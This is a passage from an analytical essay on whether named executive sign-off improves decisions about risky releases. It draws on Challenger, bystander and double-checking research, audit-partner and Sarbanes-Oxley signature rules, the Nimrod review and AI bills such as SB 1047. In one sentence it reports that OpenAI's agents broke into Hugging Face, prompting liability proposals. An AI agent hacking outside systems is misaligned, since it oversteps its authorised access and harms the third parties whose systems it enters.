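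Kilminster dropped his earlier refusal to recommend a launch, so he wasn't only trying to look consistent. He may have changed his mind because the customer was unhappy or because Mason's figures on damaged rings persuaded him, but we can't tell which from the experiments.

The board of inquiry that McDonald mentioned would have been a much better audience, because its members would be well informed, with no launch schedule to protect and no known view of the O-rings. But it would meet only if the launch went badly wrong. Managers who have convinced themselves that the boosters will work most need the prospect of an inquiry to make them careful, but it affects them least because they see no reason to prepare for one.

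### A chief executive's audience

Having an audience that will read the reasoning even if nothing goes wrong avoids this problem. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust are that audience for every Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer know this before the experts begin a draft, so in principle they have the advance notice that Kilminster lacked on the night of the telefax.

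In practice the executives may have formed an opinion long before a report reaches them, because the company may have spent months building the model and planning its release. The report also covers models they have already allowed onto the market, and Tetlock's warning about pressure to justify past conduct applies directly to those. The warning would apply less to a decision about a new model if the executives had to state, before seeing the test results, what would make them refuse to release it.

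A chief executive also probably knows most of the directors well enough to guess what they will accept. The trustees may be harder to predict, and outside reviewers harder still. Because the trust can request an outside review of any Risk Report, the executives can't rule one out while they are deciding. Knowing that a review might come can improve their decision, even if the review happens afterward.

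The yearly check on whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures is a weaker influence because it is a narrow kind of process accountability. An executive can complete every required step without explaining the decision well, whereas people in the forecasting tournament answered for the quality of their explanations.

OpenAI's rules come closer to this in one respect, because they require a written justification for accepting a risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee could question the chief executive about that justification even after a release that caused no harm. How much the justification sharpens the decision depends on when someone writes it. A delegate who takes over the decision in the last week, after the release date is fixed, could do little except defend it.

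## Whether one signer works better than many

A chief executive who decides on a release alone can't say that someone else approved it too, as a launch controller can when colleagues at the other positions said "go" in the same poll. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides. Anthropic falls between a single signer and a launch poll because two officers have to agree.

One argument for a single signer is that everyone, including the signer, knows who will be questioned about the decision. A single signer can also weigh things that no specialist is placed to compare, such as the benefits of a release against a gap in its safeguards. The argument for having many signers is that nobody at the top knows everything. The controller watching a valve knows more about it than the launch director does, and can hold the countdown without having to persuade anyone first.

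### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to work out who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that the two usual answers, blaming the person at the top for everything or blaming the whole organisation, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official personally, by what they helped to cause and whether they did so willingly.

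Many people contributed to the decision to launch Challenger. Mulloy waived the constraint on the O-rings, Lund changed his recommendation, Kilminster signed the telefax, and Reinartz decided not to tell Aldrich. Under Dennis Thompson's approach, each man answers for his own part, and a signature from Moore at the top would not relieve the others of responsibility. A rule that names only the chief executive is close to the answer Thompson rejected. It still helps identify whom to question first, but the experts who drafted the risk assessment are also accountable for their part.

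### Waiting for someone else to act

When many people share a decision, it is harder to judge each person's responsibility afterwards. Sharing also leads to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less pressure to act before the decision is made because others could act instead.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One was of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and ask for help. The students could not find out whether anyone else was helping him.

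| Who the student thought could hear | Students | Reported it before the seizure ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The victim needs only one person to help. If each of *n* bystanders has a chance *P* of helping, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the rates in the table, that gives about 85 per cent for one bystander, 86 for two and 84 for five, so four extra people added nothing by the end of the seizure. Early on, they made help less likely. After 45 seconds a lone bystander had about an even chance of having helped, while Darley and Latané calculated no chance for a group of five.

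These were small groups of students, mostly women, who couldn't communicate with each other and had no assigned duty. Those who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and the researchers thought they had never decided whether to act.

A launch poll removes much of this uncertainty, because the controller for the hydrogen valves can't assume that someone else will answer for them. McDonald was in a position closer to the bystanders' after the Thiokol teleconference, when he left it to others to tell Aldrich and Moore.

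Sharing a decision can also weaken a person's sense of having caused the result. In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018) had 20 people press a button to stop a balloon on a screen before it burst. Participants lost a few points for pressing the button and many more if the balloon burst. In half the rounds, a second player, actually a computer program, could press it instead. Among the rounds where participants had pressed the button and knew it, they rated their control over the outcome about half a point lower, on an eight-point scale, when the other player could have acted.

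The drop in people's sense of control was modest, and it didn't lead to worse results. On average, about 10 of 30 balloons burst when people played alone and 6 when they had a partner. The program was set up to help only now and then, so this isn't a fair test of teamwork, but it shows that people can feel less in control while the pair does better.

*Only giving orders?* looks at a different way of sharing a decision, in which one participant tells another what to do. It reports that people who acted on an order had a weaker sense of agency, measured indirectly by their estimates of the time between their action and its result. A manager who signs because a superior has already decided may feel something similar, though the experiment didn't involve signatures.

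### The arithmetic of extra checkers

Engineers add spare parts so that one can fail without bringing down the system, and the same reasoning seems to favour extra signers. Suppose a careful checker catches a flaw 70 per cent of the time. If checkers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing it, so two such checkers would both miss it 9 per cent of the time.

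| Checkers | Chance that each catches the flaw | Chance that all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 30% |
| Two, independent | 70% | 9% |
| Five, independent | 70% | 0.24% |
| Five, each relying on the others | 20% | 33% |

In the last row, five checkers together do worse than one careful checker. This happens only if they relax so much that each catches fewer than about 21 per cent of flaws. A pair does worse than one careful checker once each catches fewer than about 45 per cent.

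In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding people to a safeguard may weaken it, using guards at nuclear sites as an example. Many experts wanted more guards after the attacks of September 2001. Sagan warned that extra guards might leave the work to each other, or that one of them might be helping the attackers. He added that managers who felt better protected might take bigger risks.

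Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's model of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84 per cent effective, five are only 56 per cent effective, and six are useless. When Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, the group's effectiveness rose to about 92 per cent and never collapsed. With a reduction of 5 per cent, it came close to 100 per cent.

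No public data showed which curve was right, and Bunn pointed out that having more guards can also help. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and having more colleagues might persuade them to stay. Someone with a doubt about a launch may also find it easier to object with an ally in the room. Having an ally wasn't enough at Thiokol, where Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson both argued against the launch during the caucus and then gave up.

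Extra checkers also fail if they all depend on the same thing. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance computer shut down because a number was too big for it to handle, and an identical back-up did the same a few milliseconds later. On one airliner, the same maintenance staff had worked on all three engines and left the O-rings out of the oil lines on every one. Similarly, if five managers read the same summary and it leaves out the flaw, all five will miss it, however carefully they read.

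For the same reason, the later signatures in Challenger's chain of certificates added little independent knowledge of the joints.

More checkers also produce more false alarms if any one of them can stop a launch. If each wrongly rejected 5 per cent of safe launches, five independent checkers would stop about 23 per cent of them. That is hard to justify if the flaws they catch are minor, but reasonable if those flaws could kill a crew.

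### Double-checking in practice

Researchers have tested the arithmetic on inspectors and nurses, who routinely check the same thing twice. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, a task resembling breast screening. Each of two experiments compared about 20 people working alone with 40 working in pairs, in which one partner searched after the other.

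When the second inspectors couldn't see what the first had marked, Cymek found no sign of slacking. The pairs found more targets than people working alone, but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they spent less time searching than the first inspectors but found about as many targets, and the pairs still did better than people working alone.

That counts against the more pessimistic version of Sagan's argument, at least for a simple visual task in a laboratory. Cymek also reviews less encouraging studies. In a simulated chemical plant, people who monitored an automated system in pairs each checked so much less that together they covered no more of its decisions than one person did. In a document-checking task, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Reasonable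 trust, more than laziness, seems to make people check less.

Double checking has been studied more in hospitals, but the evidence for it there is weaker. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2019) found 13 studies and rated three as good. Only one of those three showed fewer errors when two nurses checked a dose.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) helps to explain why. Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But in 92.5 per cent of cases the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, and each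 took more than six minutes on average.

When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. The nurses chose which doses to check and may have been more attentive in general, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the second check. A nurse who chooses to ask for a check probably wants a colleague's opinion, while one who is required to get it may only want a second name on the chart.

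The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* defends using them selectively, which seems reasonable given so little evidence. Hospitals may also find it hard to tell whether their checks are independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that a record of two people checking a dose doesn't show that either of them did so independently.

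### What a second officer adds

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer receive the same draft Risk Report with the same comments attached. They are like the nurses in that respect, and could easily discuss the draft before either has formed a view.

Suppose the draft and comments reveal a serious flaw 80 per cent of the time, and a careful reader notices it in 70 per cent of those cases. One reader then catches 56 per cent of serious flaws, and two who read independently catch about 73 per cent, though no number of readers could catch more than 80 per cent. If the chief executive skims the report because the officer is known to be thorough, most of the second reader's benefit disappears. The document-checking result suggests that such skimming is more likely with a good officer than with a mediocre one.

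The RSO can add more by knowing things that aren't in the report. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, because conditions that disrupt one instrument may not affect the others. Downer calls this functional diversity and notes that it never gives perfect independence. Similarly, the RSO may learn from a staff complaint that a team rushed its tests, even if the draft presents the results without comment. An RSO who signs based on the draft alone loses this advantage.

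A second approver also prevents the chief executive from going ahead alone. This matters even if both officers have noticed the same risks, because they may disagree about whether a risk is worth taking, and the company then has to deal with the disagreement before it can proceed.

Anthropic could improve the arrangement with little extra work by having each officer write down a judgement before hearing the other's. Cymek's results suggest that this would keep both of them making an effort, and the board would see where they had differed.

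### What a lone chief executive gives up

In a launch poll, each person watches different instruments. The controller for the hydrogen valves won't catch a mistake by the person watching the weather, so the multiplication in the table doesn't apply to the poll.

OpenAI's chief executive gets specialist knowledge through the Safety Advisory Group, but the group's recommendation may combine several people's judgements. If a biologist has a serious doubt and everyone else is satisfied, the doubt has to remain in the recommendation after the group's discussion, and the chief executive then has to find it persuasive. In a launch poll, the biologist would say "no-go" directly to the person running the poll.

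A chief executive who decides alone is better placed to weigh risks against each other and can't assume that a colleague will catch a mistake. Both advantages depend on the information that reaches the person deciding, and Moore had very little information about the risks when he declared Challenger ready.

The two arrangements can work together, as at NASA, where officials judge the whole mission after hearing from each position. OpenAI already tracks three kinds of dangerous capability, so it could ask the head of testing for each one to say "go" or "no-go" before the chief executive decides. Somebody would also have to look for dangers outside these three categories, like the cold joints that Challenger's launch criteria left out.

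## Signatures required by law, and whether they changed conduct

AI companies wrote their own approval rules and can rewrite them. In some other fields, lawmakers or regulators have required named sign-off across a whole profession from a fixed date, so researchers can compare its work before and after. These comparisons are less controlled than the laboratory experiments on accountability, but the signers had careers and money at stake.

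### Audit partners

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. A partner at the audit firm leads the work, but in some countries the opinion used to carry only the firm's name. The United Kingdom's Companies Act changed this by requiring the partner to sign personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, examined the first year after the change. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they looked for signs of it in the accounts. One sign was abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from estimates and timing rather than cash and that the company's business doesn't explain. Large abnormal accruals can mean that managers are manipulating the results.

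Carcello and Li found that abnormal accruals fell after the rule, and that companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, for example by narrowly avoiding a loss. Auditors more often issued qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts. Reported earnings became more informative to investors, and audit fees rose.

The results offer some support for the idea that a signature improves the work. Greater caution among partners could explain the extra reservations, but the accounts also changed, and caution alone is a poor explanation for more informative earnings. The higher fees suggest that the improvement cost money, either because partners ordered more checks or because they charged for the personal risk.

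The main doubt is that the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be strict. Carcello and Li compared the British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, and their conclusion generally held. The comparison only partly resolves the doubt, because the crisis affected each country differently.

Blay and colleagues (2014) found no substantial change in several measures of audit quality after the Netherlands, which had no tradition of partner signatures, began requiring them. Their paper, *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, compared Dutch audits under the requirement with earlier Dutch audits and with British audits from before Britain had its own rule.

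In 2009, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors in the United States, suggested requiring audit partners to sign reports in their own names. It argued that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable. The large audit firms replied that partners already had reputations to protect and inspectors to satisfy, and that a personal signature would expose them to lawsuits and falsely suggest that one person had done a team's work. After six years of argument, the board settled for requiring firms to name the partner on a separate form, filed within 35 days after the report first appears in a company's official documents. The rule applies to audit reports issued since 31 January 2017. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name.

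Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, tested the American rule using difference-in-differences. Suppose that, after the rule took effect, the share of clients with suspicious accounts fell from 10 to 7 per cent among newly named partners and from 10 to 8 per cent among partners whose names were already public. Something other than the rule probably caused two points of the first group's three-point fall, so the method attributes only one point to it.

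The study used two main comparison groups: companies that had already identified their audit partner at the annual meeting and posted the material online, and companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect. Against these groups, eight of the nine measures of quality showed no significant effect, although a simple before-and-after comparison had suggested that several improved. On the ninth measure, companies reported bad news sooner relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4 per cent compared with the first group, but not clearly compared with the second.

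Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the same first year, finding better audits, higher fees and shorter delays. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that an earlier version of that paper compared each company mainly with its own previous year, so it couldn't separate the rule's effect from other changes. Cunningham and colleagues used comparison groups, which makes their less favourable result more convincing.

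The result covers only the first year, and for most measures the data could not rule out small effects, of up to a third of a standard deviation. Investors didn't seem to care much at first either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) reports that early research found no significant market reaction when the forms came out.

Dutch partners also signed, apparently without much effect, so the difference between signing and being named on a form may not explain the different results. Another explanation is that American partners already faced inspectors, possible personal penalties and frequent lawsuits, so one more reason to be careful made little difference.

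### Chief executives and their accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each company with publicly traded shares to certify every annual and quarterly report. Under section 302, they state that, based on their knowledge, the report "does not contain any untrue statement of a material fact". They also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls (its checks on its own figures) and have evaluated them.

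Section 906 requires a second certificate and adds criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the false certification was wilful.

The HealthSouth case was an early test of section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Managers at the hospital company had invented billions of dollars in profit. Weston Smith, a former finance chief, pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included false certification. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, went to trial, where several former finance chiefs testified against him. But his lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. Prosecutors have since brought few cases under section 906 and have relied mostly on older fraud laws.

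Scrushy's acquittal shows how much depends on the words "based on their knowledge". An executive who wasn't told about a fraud has certified honestly, and one who knew can be acquitted if prosecutors can't prove it. Jesse Moore could truthfully have signed a similar statement about Challenger's O-rings, because no one had told him of Thiokol's objections. The drafters of the Act tried to close this gap by making executives vouch for the internal controls that should alert them to problems.

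Research suggests that some accounting behaviour changed after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Cohen, Dey and Lys reported in 2008 that managers had increasingly used accruals to manage earnings until the Act, and then did so less. But managers made more use of business decisions to reach their targets, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts at the end of a quarter. These decisions can harm a company more than an optimistic accounting estimate does, and a chief executive can certify the resulting accounts without lying.

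Investors' reactions were mixed. In June 2002, before the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of nearly a thousand of the largest companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. Most had a deadline in August. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found in 2007 that the certifications hardly moved share prices. Hirtle found in 2006 that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chiefs certified. Outsiders find a bank's loans hard to value, so investors may have learned more from an executive's oath at a bank than at other companies.

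None of this evidence separates the effect of the signature from the effects of other changes. The Act also created the audit regulator, required tests of internal controls and protected whistleblowers, just as Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was collapsing. Executives therefore had several new reasons to be careful, and no comparable group of large American companies was subject to all the other reforms but exempt from the certificate.

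### Senior managers in British banks

After the 2008 banking crisis, British regulators struggled to penalise the people who had run the failed banks, because decisions had passed through many committees. In 2013, a parliamentary commission recommended assigning every important responsibility to a particular person. The Senior Managers Regime has applied this idea to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019.

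Under the regime, regulators must approve each senior manager, and the firm must give each one a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. An earlier version would have made managers prove that they had taken those steps. Parliament dropped that requirement before the regime began, so regulators now have to prove that the manager did not take them.

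This reaches further than an American certificate because a manager who didn't know about a problem can still be at fault for not having looked. In April 2018, for example, the bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer during the move, £81,620. It found that he hadn't ensured that the bank got enough assurance that the supplier running the system was ready.

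Challenger's booster managers also accepted a contractor's word that its part was ready. Abarca had to answer for how well he had checked a similar assurance, though nobody accused him of lying.

There have been few such cases. Regulators imposed the first penalty under the regime in 2018, when they fined Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. His case and the few others show little about how often managers fail to take reasonable steps. The low count could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators still find the cases hard to prove.

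In its own evaluation, published in December 2020, the regulator reported that about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. However, the firms were answering the body that supervises them, and there was no group of British banks outside the regime to compare them with. Managers may also have responded by keeping better records of their decisions, which would help them at a hearing even if the decisions had not improved.

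The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports a widespread wish in the industry to streamline the regime "without undermining its benefits". Banks pay for the approvals and the paperwork, so their support for keeping the core of the regime is some evidence of its value, although few would tell their regulator that they wanted less accountability.

The government and the regulators consulted on reforms to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime between July and October 2025 and settled the first changes on 22 April 2026. According to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), they want to halve the burden of the regime while keeping "robust individual accountability". Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists changes to criminal record checks, references, the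 statements of responsibilities and the 12-week rule, which lets a firm temporarily cover a senior manager's absence without first getting approval for the stand-in. Deeper cuts need an act of Parliament. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also proposes to give regulators less time to decide whether to approve a manager.

The reforms so far are mostly about the cost of identifying the responsible person, and leave the duty to take reasonable steps in place.

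### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, and OpenAI has proposed the same kind of document for its training runs. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, reported in October 2009 that the safety case was "riddled with errors". BAE Systems, which wrote most of it, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and had not made this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off although nobody there had read BAE's reports, and the ministry's project team then accepted the work.

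Haddon-Cave thought that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, when it was their best chance of finding the fault. The shuttle's managers had been similarly reassured by every flight that landed safely with eroded O-rings. In both cases, several organisations had signed off on a conclusion that few people had examined.

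The Review criticised ten people by name as well as the organisations. It also called for clearer personal responsibility, and in 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, which created a chain of duty holders, officers who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying under their command. The lowest duty holder is typically a station commander, the next is a more senior commander, and the highest is the head of the service. Duty holders who can't reduce a risk to a tolerable level must stop the activity or take the problem to the next person up the chain.

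This made people accountable for a continuing risk rather than for a document. A signer might forget a safety case once it is approved, but a duty holder remains accountable for the aircraft, including for faults that nobody had recorded when they took the job.

The effect of duty holders on safety is uncertain. The ministry introduced them throughout military aviation, alongside a new regulator and new rules, so no group of aircraft was left unchanged for comparison. The Nimrod MR2 fleet retired in March 2010. Fatal military accidents are also rare, and their number depends on how much the forces fly and where, so even a clear fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to duty holders. The Review provides much stronger evidence of how a sign-off can fail than later experience provides of how to make one work.

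### California's signature clause

American lawmakers came closest to requiring a named signature from AI developers with California's SB 1047, a bill State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered very large models, which by June meant those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing power. The signature requirement remained through every later round of amendments, but the penalty attached to it changed.

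The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it stood on 8 April, required two certificates. A developer that judged a model safe before training it had to certify the basis for that judgment "under penalty of perjury", but the clause didn't specify who should sign. For other covered models, a senior officer had to sign a yearly certificate of compliance. A version from later that month put the officer's certificate under penalty of perjury as well, and that requirement remained in the 5 June text.

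| Version of SB 1047 | Who signs for compliance | Consequence of a false certificate or statement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer" | Perjury attached to the separate safety certificate, which named no signer |
| Later in April to June 2024 | The same officer | Perjury |
| After the August amendments | The same officer | Existing law on false documents sent to a public agency |

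Critics concentrated on the perjury clause. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes the claim, promoted by the start-up investor Y Combinator, that developers could go to jail over mistakes. This was an exaggeration, because perjury requires knowingly stating something false, and the April bill also protected a developer that made a good-faith error, reported it in time and stopped using the model. Still, an officer who had to certify what a model would be able to do before it was trained had some reason to fear how a prosecutor might read that prediction after a disaster.

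Wiener removed the clause in August. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that "certifications" had become "statements", which developers would send to the state's Attorney General. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. He wrote that the amended bill created no new criminal liability, though a knowingly false statement could still break existing law.

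The California Legislature's *SB 1047* required the officer's statement to assess what serious harms the model might cause and whether the company's precautions might be insufficient. The statement also had to include "a description of the process used by the signing officer to verify compliance", listing the materials the officer had reviewed, the tests that supported the statement and the outsiders who had helped to confirm it. From 2026, the bill also required a yearly outside audit, signed by the lead auditor.

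This is close to what the experiments on accountability support, because the officer would know in advance that they had to explain their reasoning to an official with no stake in the release. The timing was less helpful, because the first statement was due up to 30 days after the model went into use. An officer could therefore sign it after the decision, when they had most reason to defend it. A separate clause forbade releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but it applied to the developer and required no signature before release.

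The heaviest penalties also fell on the company, and the bill set no separate fine for the signing officer. For the most serious violations, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

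Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) reports that he objected to regulating models by their cost and size instead of their function. No officer signed a statement under the bill, so its effect on conduct cannot be measured.

### What the rules since then ask of a person

In 2025, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which has no equivalent of the signing officer. The other main rules also leave most of the choice to companies.

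| Rule | Words closest to a sign-off | Who they identify |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A developer's framework must cover "internal governance practices" | No individual |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | A safety protocol must "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance" | Senior staff chosen by the developer |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Companies commit to defining "clear responsibilities" for managing risks | Types of post, with examples |
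| White House Accord (September 2026) | Each company will "empower an internal team" and "designate an independent committee" of its board | A team and a committee |

California's *SB 53* requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also describe how they review their risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model. The Attorney General enforces these duties through a civil penalty on the developer. A company can therefore comply without telling the state who approved a release.

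The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, went slightly further than California's law. It would have made senior staff responsible for compliance, but it didn't specify their rank or require them to sign anything. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The European code is the most specific about how a company should divide responsibility for risk. It accompanies the EU's AI Act, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements for their most capable models. It separates responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their owners, and giving independent assurance. It suggests the head of research or the head of product, for example, as risk owners. This division resembles the British banking regime's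 statements of responsibilities, but no regulator has to approve the people in these posts, and the Act's fines fall on the company.

President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The company heads signed by name but made its promises on behalf of their companies. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the closing pledge that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

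The Accord provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. The committee must also see that the company fixes any problems. But the quoted text doesn't require a chief executive to approve a model, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the pledge "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports Senator Richard Blumenthal's reply that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound.

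He was right about enforcement, but a public promise gives journalists and shareholders specific questions to ask each company, such as who sits on its committee and what the auditor found.

### Proposals to make executives liable

Some lawmakers wanted more than voluntary promises after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 12 September 2026, California congressman Ro Khanna argued that people who create an AI that does illegal things should face "liability or criminal sanction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

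Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make those who run or develop AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage through hacking. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it "knew, or had reason to know" that its agent could hack.

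Murphy said the bill would force the heads of large AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". The summary of its provisions refers only to operators and developers. A developer is usually a company, which can't go to prison. To convict a chief executive, prosecutors would probably have to connect that person to the missing safeguards. A signed approval would make this easier, but the reported provisions don't require one.

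The phrase "had reason to know" matters more than the talk of prison. It would weaken the defence that worked for Scrushy, because a developer couldn't escape liability by failing to read its own test results. British regulators similarly ask what steps a manager should reasonably have taken.

A Senate proposal under discussion in mid-September was aimed at companies. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as reasonable, and thought the measure was unlikely to become law because Trump had suggested he wouldn't sign new rules.

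Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the harshest penalty. Under his bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. The bill would punish people for building a forbidden system, so it has little bearing on how carefully someone approves a permitted one.

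*No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) makes the fullest argument for personal liability. Tsetis, who co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, wrote in October that nothing yet held AI leaders personally accountable under the law, whatever their companies had promised. He recalled that his own liability kept him awake at night and made him look for dangers that weren't on any checklist, insist on hearing about problems early, and accept delays even when they cost money.

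American law treats the food industry unusually strictly. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 after inspectors found rodents in one of its food warehouses. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended the violation, only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct it.

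Tsetis gives a believable account of how liability could influence a conscientious founder, but he is one successful founder recalling his own conduct, and he can't know how he would have run the company without the threat of liability. The studies of auditors give some reason to expect a smaller effect, at least where people already worry about their reputations and lawsuits. AI executives may have more room for improvement than American audit partners did, because fewer outsiders inspect their work.

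He would hold leaders liable if they released a system knowing that it posed serious risks, underfunded their safety teams, ignored warnings or hid problems from regulators, but not for every failure. Investigators might never prove what a chief executive knew, but they could find a safety team's budget and its unanswered warnings in the company's records.

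## The argument that a signature mainly settles who is blamed

Critics of named sign-off think disasters like Challenger come more from how an organisation works than from one person's choice. In their view, a signature gives everybody an obvious person to blame, and people stop looking for other causes once they have blamed that person. This makes it more likely that an inquiry will look only for whoever approved the release and never examine, for example, the safety team's budget. Colleagues who see the signer blamed also report fewer problems, which makes another disaster more likely.

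A critic who believes all this can still accept that signing makes the signer a little more careful, but object that the organisation loses more than it gains.

### How an organisation gets used to a danger

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, makes the best-known case for looking beyond individuals. Vaughan first suspected that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but her research persuaded her that they had mostly followed the rules. When O-rings came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on a later flight then looked normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her account implies that another manager in Mulloy's job might well have signed the same waivers.

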